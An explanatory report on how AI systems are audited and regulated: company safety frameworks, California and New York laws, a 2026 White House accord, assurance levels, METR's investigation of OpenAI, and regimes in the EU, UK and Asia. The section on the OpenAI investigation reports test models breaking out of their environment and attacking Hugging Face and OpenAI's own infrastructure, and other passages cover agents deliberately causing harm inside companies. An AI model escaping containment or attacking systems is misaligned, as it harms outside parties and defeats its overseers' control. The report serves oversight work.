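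Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during the development of a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic in the same period, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision, and neither company gave outsiders a vote.

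Such a policy can still lead to real precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because its tests were inconclusive and it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The policy allowed this caution, but an outsider could not have required it.

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least 5 of 20 practice networks without human help. Its testers give a new model one hour per network, and the model gets into 4, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. An auditor can confirm the count, but the model might have got into 7 with ten hours per network. A competitor with a threshold of 3 would have added safeguards to the same model. If the framework lets the testers choose the time limit and the developer choose the threshold, the auditor can report only that the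 developer followed its own rules.

A frontier developer writes its entire framework, including its limits on risk, and can rewrite it. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company choose its own limits on risk, but an outside committee wrote the standard's clauses, and a certified company cannot delete any of them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It saw little sense in keeping such a promise alone while competitors pressed ahead. Both companies published the changes, but customers who had relied on the old wording had no say in them.

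It is reasonable to let companies write these policies, because their staff see new capabilities months before anybody else and a threshold that a committee agreed on in 2024 would probably have been obsolete by 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also has each signatory write its own framework for the same reason. But this argument is stronger for letting companies choose the tests than for letting them choose how much danger to accept, because the public bears most of that danger.

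### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes part of this compulsory. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

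The framework must explain how the developer sets and tests its thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Before releasing a new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and says how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must justify the redactions.

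The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework or a materially false statement about it. In the hacking example, if the model got into 6 of the 20 networks, the developer would be in breach if it released the model without the promised safeguards. If the developer had set its threshold at 10, the same release would comply. The developer could also raise the threshold later without anyone's approval, if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

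New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it after the governor signed it in December 2025, and most of it now follows California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
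| Normal deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State body that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Under both laws, then, the state can punish a developer for breaking its commitments but will often depend on the developer's own reports or on employees who speak up to learn of violations. The Illinois audit should make these easier to find, since the auditor has a right to the developer's records.

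### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

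*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document, one page of which holds the signatures. The accord's substance is four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company agrees to do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and keep them from hacking | Which capabilities are too dangerous, and what result counts as a failure |
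| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they may see and how often they come |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company acts on them | Whether anybody outside the company sees the reports |

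The wording of the third layer matters most to an outsider because it lets the company set the standard it is audited against. Under the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If the company intends its filter to block half of all dangerous requests, and it does, the auditor can approve it.

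Desai, whose audit firm would gain from stricter rules, describes another way the layers could fail. An evaluator finds a serious vulnerability, and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. If the evaluator gives way, the board committee receives a softened report and has little to act on.

A board committee also needs to hear about problems that executives would rather ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that reports directly to independent directors might have got a different response, but that depends on the directors, and the accord doesn't define their independence either.

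Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that, for now, a company that ignores it faces no stated consequences.

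The Federal Trade Commission might still intervene if a developer falsely claims to follow the accord, but a developer can easily make the statement "we partner with an independent evaluator" true.

### The argument over self-policing

The administration's main argument is that regulation would slow an industry that the United States leads. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and described the race with China as having a winner and a loser (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

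Cost is also part of the case. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the compliance regime created by varying state laws as inconsistent and costly. New York amended the RAISE Act to match California's SB 53, so these two laws are weak examples of this. The complaint would be stronger if several states required separate audits under different criteria.

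Some outside experts see merit in the approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer. The companies can also point to recent restraint. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model.

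Critics answer that a company under competitive pressure won't always stop. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents and expects the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. The same gap between private gain and public harm weakens client-paid audits.

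Another objection is that the accord may change very little. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to, as several did in commitments to the White House in 2023. Views also differ on how much is left to do. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

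Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board would need independence from the companies as well as technical skill. Some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. The donations don't show that anybody received favours, but they would make it harder for the public to trust a board that Trump had picked.

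Secrecy is another problem for federal oversight. The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. If the criteria stay confidential, a developer can announce that its model went through federal review, but customers cannot tell what the reviewers looked for.

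On the evidence so far, the accord usefully lists who should check a frontier developer but gives poor criteria for judging what they find. An audit clause requiring a minimum level of access, a yearly deadline and a published summary would add only a few lines, and it would give companies definite requirements against which a failure could be identified.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit of a frontier developer can establish. The lowest level is a limited examination of one system, and the highest is an audit that could detect a company's lies.

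| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says about that system | How that system behaved, given those assumptions |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including how the company makes decisions | Less of what the company says | How well the company manages its risks as a whole |
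| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems, processes and risks | Few of the company's claims | The same, with much greater confidence |
| AAL-4 | Enough to discover whether the company is hiding something important | No important claim | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models has crossed its hacking threshold. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the model the developer gave her. At AAL-2, she could also read the developer's own test records and ask staff whether they use a stronger, unreleased model. At AAL-3, she would look for such a model herself, for example by checking what the company's computers had been running. At AAL-4, she would need to be able to find it even if the company had taken steps to hide it.

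The levels measure confidence in an auditor's conclusion, and a high level does not mean the developer is safe. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with good reason that a company's safeguards are inadequate. Companies will be tempted to advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade, so a buyer would still need to read the findings.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessors rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad result. Developers that grant more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can heavily influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish. Even a skilled auditor has to take a great deal on trust under these conditions.

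AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for all frontier developers, meaning those no more than about a year behind the best models, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leaders. Much of the difference is that AAL-2 examines the company as well as its products. Testing only the public chatbot would miss the harm an unreleased model can cause, for instance if it is stolen or if staff give it access to internal systems.

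AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditing at the top level is difficult because the auditor must establish that something does not exist. Model files can be copied, and a large developer runs a huge number of computing jobs, so the auditor would need records of those jobs that the company could not alter. The auditor would also need to study the models closely without creating a new way for outsiders to steal them. Brundage and colleagues suggest, among other things, letting an AI system summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary. They want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on such methods, and the leading developers to host early trials.

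Developers often object that auditors would put their secrets at risk. The paper replies that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers under strict terms. This argument is persuasive for AAL-2, which requires the kinds of records and interviews that companies already share, but less so for AAL-4, where auditors would need access to almost anything they asked for.

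### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case of outside scrutiny followed an accident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit evaluator, urged independent investigations of such incidents, and OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour, The Decoder reported. According to the newsletter Platformer, no law required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did.

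The terms are set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who worked under contract to METR |
| Time on site | Six days in three visits, between 29 July and 16 August |
| Period under investigation | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose |
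| Main evidence | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts of the models' work, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI gave free credits for using its models, of which METR spent about $400,000 |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |

The investigators had much better access than most evaluators get. They worked on OpenAI's premises, questioned its staff and read the models' raw written reasoning. The visits also show why investigators need to be able to return. OpenAI had planned for the work to take two days, but the investigators raised questions about how it had compiled the data and then pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts.

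The scope was narrow, excluding earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI investigated the affair and its plans to prevent another. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outside researchers' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so the outside analysis is not an endorsement of that report.

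To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days on site, each of the three investigators would have had to finish about 72 very long ones a day. They therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Most of the credits presumably paid for this. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on agents could weaken the investigation. If the agents ran on OpenAI's models, the investigation also had the kind of technical dependence that Ghanem and Al-Bander warn about, because a blind spot in the models could have affected both the incident and the analysis of it.

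A small non-profit could hardly have spent $400,000 of its own money on one investigation, so the amount of evidence the team could analyse depended on how much computing OpenAI was willing to fund. A regulator or a pooled fund could pay for the computing instead. Auditors would then depend on the company's goodwill only for access.

METR was unusually open about the pressure on its judgement. It relies on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns affected decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from OpenAI, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. At the front of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text says so. This is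 good practice because readers can otherwise only guess what a redaction hides. OpenAI did limit direct quotation of the models' reasoning to 30 passages, while METR's private version had more than 100.

The investigation is hard to assign to an assurance level. The investigators had deeper evidence about the July incident than AAL-1 normally involves, but they relied on OpenAI to supply complete data and did not assess the company as a whole, which AAL-2 requires. Customers could learn a lot from the investigation about what happened in those few days, but they would need a different one to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards now work.

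For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside those companies. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. Four competitors accepted the same evaluator, which is progress towards a common measure. But if the published version contains less about one company than another, readers can't tell whether METR found less or the company approved less.

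## How do countries differ in what they ask for and accept as proof?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models in France and South Korea as well as the United States, and the software company could also sell its ranking tool abroad. Evidence that satisfied an American customer may have no legal weight there, and a foreign regulator may want records that no American customer asked for.

The table compares the main approaches by who writes the criteria, who checks compliance, what evidence the checks produce, and what legal effect that evidence has.

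| Place | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | Evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Lawmakers, with detail from European standards bodies | Usually the company, sometimes an outside body | Technical file and signed declaration | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Lawmakers, with detail from a voluntary code | The developer, outside evaluators and the European Commission | Safety framework and model reports | Duties are binding, and the code is one way to meet them |
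| United Kingdom | Standards bodies and sector regulators | Whoever the company hires | Whatever the company and its customer agree on | No general AI requirement |
| Singapore | A government agency and its foundation | The company or an outside tester | Process checks and test results | None |
| Japan | Ministries | The company | Its own records | None, though the government can investigate |
| South Korea | Lawmakers and a ministry | The company, with optional certifiers | Risk plans, records, optional certificates | Duties are binding, and a certificate helps in public purchasing |
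| China | Regulators and a national standards committee | The company or a hired assessor, then the regulator | Security assessment with test scores | Required before some public services launch |
| United States | NIST, private bodies and some states | The company and private auditors | Certificates, reports and tests | Varies by state and sector |

A country can be strict about whether evidence is legally required but relaxed about who produces it, or the reverse. The EU will be able to fine the software company for selling its ranking tool without the required evidence, but the company may produce all of that evidence itself. Singapore's pilots used outside testers, but the results had no legal effect.

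### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Annex I also covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The ranking tool falls under Annex III. The triage tool probably falls under both, because emergency triage is a listed use and the software is likely to count as a medical device.

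The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, give buyers instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the company has nearly as much discretion over what is appropriate as it has over its risk tolerance under NIST's framework. But a European regulator can decide that the company chose the wrong level, whereas under NIST's framework the company's decision is final.

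For most uses on the first list, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for the system, and checks that it designed and built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

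The careless competitor could go through the same steps and sign the same declaration. But that declaration, unlike a claim of alignment with NIST's framework, would expose it to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two. With a turnover of €1 million, the competitor would risk at most €30,000, and if regulators caught one such company in fifty each year, the expected fine would be at most €600 a year. Proper testing would cost far more. The larger threat is that a regulator can order the tool off the market.

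Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, public bodies that enforce equality law will also be able to obtain documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work. A rejected applicant could therefore complain to such a body, which could ask for the bias test.

The same regulation addresses the ranking company's earlier problem of needing to know applicants' ethnicity to test for bias. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends the permission to cover businesses that use those systems, as well as other AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary.

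### When the EU requires an outside body

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products before they go on sale. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Products on the second list need one where their own safety law requires it, as EU medical device law does for most software that informs treatment. Under the Omnibus, the provider of a system on both lists follows the procedure in the product law. The triage tool will therefore most likely need an outside check, while the ranking tool won't.

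A notified body can investigate more deeply than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally would. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can request the training and test data if needed, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can access the trained model.

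The Omnibus also defines more specifically which kinds of AI each body may assess. The body's designation will carry codes for these kinds, with separate codes for text processing, image processing, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. California's agency has not yet decided how narrowly to define an auditor's expertise.

The weak point is that the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. National authorities supervise the bodies, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to assign the bodies to providers at random or to repeat a fixed share of their tests.

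### What a harmonised standard proves

Harmonised standards are supposed to spell out what the law's general requirements mean for providers, such as reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, and their joint committee drafts them. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

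From then on, a company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the company did not comply. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only such standard so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the presumption took effect on 14 October, when the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the presumption on 23 July, almost three months before it took effect.

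The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and the other nine include accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still working on the rest in October 2026. In the EU too, process standards have come first. The ranking company can gain a presumption that its management system is adequate, but no harmonised standard yet specifies how to measure accuracy or bias.

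An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act because, according to the European Commission, the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires. The standard is about how an organisation pursues its own objectives, whereas the Act is about whether a particular product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A certified company can reuse many of its records, such as training files and internal audits, but it still has to show how they meet each article of the Act.

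Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the standards-writing process, and the European Commission had to reply. In its FAQ, the Commission says the drafting committee includes experts from industry, society and academia, and that its own representatives attend meetings without drafting. The complaint has force because some of the choices are political rather than technical. Engineers can say how to measure a gap between women's and men's selection rates, but not how large a gap is acceptable, and job applicants rarely have the time or money to sit on a standards committee.

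### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

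Under the safety chapter, the developer has independent outside evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. These exceptions are broad as long as evaluators are scarce. Even so, the White House accord has no comparable rule for when outside testing is necessary.

A developer that signs the code has an accepted way to show compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for these models. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and has to explain how it meets them by other means.

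The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Judging by the work METR put into a single incident at OpenAI, 36 people could not examine every important model in depth. The Commission began in November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

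### The EU's new timetable

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
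| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

A system already on the market when the duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The ranking company could release a version in November 2027 and sell it for years without the new evidence. Buyers in 2029 therefore can't assume that every hiring tool on sale has been through the EU procedure.

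Notified bodies may also be short of time. Those that already assess products such as medical devices can cover AI under existing arrangements for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for both designating the bodies and assessing the devices. The calculation is correct, although Team-NB's members would do this work and would gain from an extension.

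### The United Kingdom's bet on professionals

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Sector regulators, such as those for finance, deal with AI in their own fields, and the government has tried to improve the market for AI assurance instead. A September 2025 roadmap from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that this market generated £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 employees. Firms that check other companies' systems make up a fairly small part of it. The forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 assumes that Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. It is better read as an ambition, because it would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

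The department found that buyers could not tell good assurance from bad. Some organisations issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The department considered three remedies.

| Remedy | Who or what gets approval | Main drawback in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual auditor | Few relevant courses, and no agreement on what the profession covers |
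| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Slow and expensive, and could freeze methods that experts still dispute |
| Accreditation | The audit firm | Too few standards to assess firms against |

The department chose to start with individuals. It planned a consortium to develop the profession, beginning with a code of ethics and a list of skills, and thought it was too early to create a regulator for auditors. Groves and colleagues say that professionalising a field can also involve codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices, most of which take years to build.

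There is a good case for this order, because a skilled auditor can adapt as methods change, whereas a certified method has to be approved again. The department cited cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, which takes six months to a year on average. A frontier developer might release several models in that time. But Gujarat's auditors were dishonest despite their qualifications. Professional certification would help a buyer find someone able to test the ranking tool, but it wouldn't change who hires that person.

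The roadmap also promised work on what information auditors should be able to see, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. The government that published it has since left office, and GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a paper of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. None of the promises was law, so the new ministers can drop them without a vote in Parliament. An audit firm should treat the consortium and the fund as plans unless the current government confirms them.

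Work that depends less on ministers is more likely to survive. UKAS has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and BCS, the professional body for computing, describes professional bodies working together on the skills and ethics that AI assurance needs. Neither effort would give a certificate special legal effect in Britain.

### Singapore's tests of working applications

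Singapore began with a tool, AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022 and later released as open-source software. For the process checks, a company answers questions under eleven principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, and points to supporting documents. It can then run technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability on its own computers. The resulting report has no overall pass mark, so the ranking company could use AI Verify to present its selection rates neatly, but a buyer would still have to decide whether they were good enough.

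Since the company runs AI Verify itself, the result is first-party evidence. The Global AI Assurance Pilot of February 2025 instead required an external party to test a generative AI application that was live or about to go live, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The tester had to examine the whole application, not only the model inside it, and had to run technical tests rather than check processes.

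The AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used such applications with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The participants came from ten industries, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

The main lesson was that what to test depends on the setting. A clinic can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a help desk for staff, even if both use the same language model. The testers often had to create test data because the organisations had none. They also found it useful to examine intermediate steps, such as which documents an application retrieved, as well as its final answer. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Many testers used language models to grade outputs, but a person who knew the field had to check the grades.

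These lessons are credible because they came from working systems, but the pilot can't show how an average company would respond to an outside test. The participants volunteered, and a company with something to hide probably wouldn't have done so. The organisers also wanted to encourage AI adoption and help the assurance market grow, which gave them a reason to emphasise success.

The organisers followed the pilot with a voluntary "starter kit" on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks on the application. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* described the kit as open for consultation. A permanent programme opened on 7 July 2025, and the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) still listed it as ongoing in May 2026. The programme's value to an outsider depends on what each company publishes, since no law gives the results any special weight.

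### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan relies most on persuasion. Two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, with separate advice for developers, providers and business users. Under a 2025 law on promoting AI, businesses must try to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give advice, but the law contains no fines. A company's main evidence is therefore its own records, and the main penalty for poor records is embarrassment if an investigation becomes public.

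South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. The ranking company would need a risk management plan, a way to explain results, human supervision and records of what it did. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

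Verification under the Korean law is voluntary but rewarded. Companies should make an effort to have high-impact systems verified or certified in advance, and public bodies that buy such systems should give priority to certified ones. A company that sells to the state may therefore find it hard to go without a certificate. As in the signalling example, certifiers need to be strict when certification is rewarded in this way.

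China has gone furthest in setting pass marks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is guidance on risks and safeguards. But a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens to the public. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, describes how to test such a service. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

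Outsiders can check these numbers, whereas NIST's framework provides no such check. The limit on refusing harmless questions is particularly sensible, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly on safety. However, because of sampling error, a model that just passes may have a true rate below the threshold. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%.

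The larger difficulty for a foreign buyer is that the test treats material the Chinese government considers politically harmful as unacceptable, along with discrimination and commercial violations. A model might score 95% because it avoids discrimination or because it avoids criticising the state. The ranking tool probably wouldn't have to take the test, because it generates no content for the public.

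### The United States by comparison

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's procedure or South Korea's law. It relies on NIST's guidance, private auditors and state laws such as those in Texas and California.

American evidence is therefore unusually varied, and buyers have to work out what each document covers. But private bodies can change their criteria within months. AIUC was already selling certificates for AI agents while the EU's standards committee was still missing its deadlines. Europe will have stronger evidence if authorities inspect the files, because a false declaration there will carry a penalty even if the customer never complains.

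### Getting evidence across a border

Suppose the ranking company wants to use the file it prepared for the American shop chain to sell in France. The corrected version passed the four-fifths rule, but that means little in France, because EU discrimination law has no fixed ratio. The counts of women and men selected are still useful, because a French employer can compare them with whatever gap it considers acceptable. The employer should also test the tool on its own applicants, who may differ from the American ones.

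Crosswalks help with documents in the same way. Singapore has mapped its eleven principles to the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's Hiroshima code, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. Japan and the United States have matched Japan's business guidelines with NIST's framework. But a crosswalk only compares texts, so it doesn't make a Singaporean test report proof of compliance with the AI Act.

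Countries can also share a standard but give it different legal effects. BSI has issued EN 18286 as a British standard with the same requirements. A British company can follow it to prepare for the EU market, where it supports a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It has no such effect in Britain, which has no AI Act.

Mutual recognition of accreditation allows certificates issued in one country to be accepted in another. National accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS send assessors to examine one another. Those that pass join an international arrangement, now run by Global ACI, and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. If the arrangement covers the relevant kind of certificate, a British buyer can rely on a certifier that ANAB accredited without asking UKAS to examine it again. But the certificate may still not satisfy British law.

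The rules are tighter where a certificate has legal force. Under the AI Act, a body outside the EU can act as a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU allowing it. BSI's British arm lost its status as an EU notified body for medical devices after Brexit, and BSI now does that work through a Dutch subsidiary. A British maker of triage software would need a notified body like that subsidiary. The ranking company can instead assess itself from Leeds, but it must appoint a representative in the EU.

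Test results are the hardest evidence to use across countries, because laboratories can use the same words for different methods. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* describes how Singapore and Japan have worked on this together through a network of government AI safety institutes. Their joint report examined whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, so English-only test results are weak evidence for a buyer in Tokyo.

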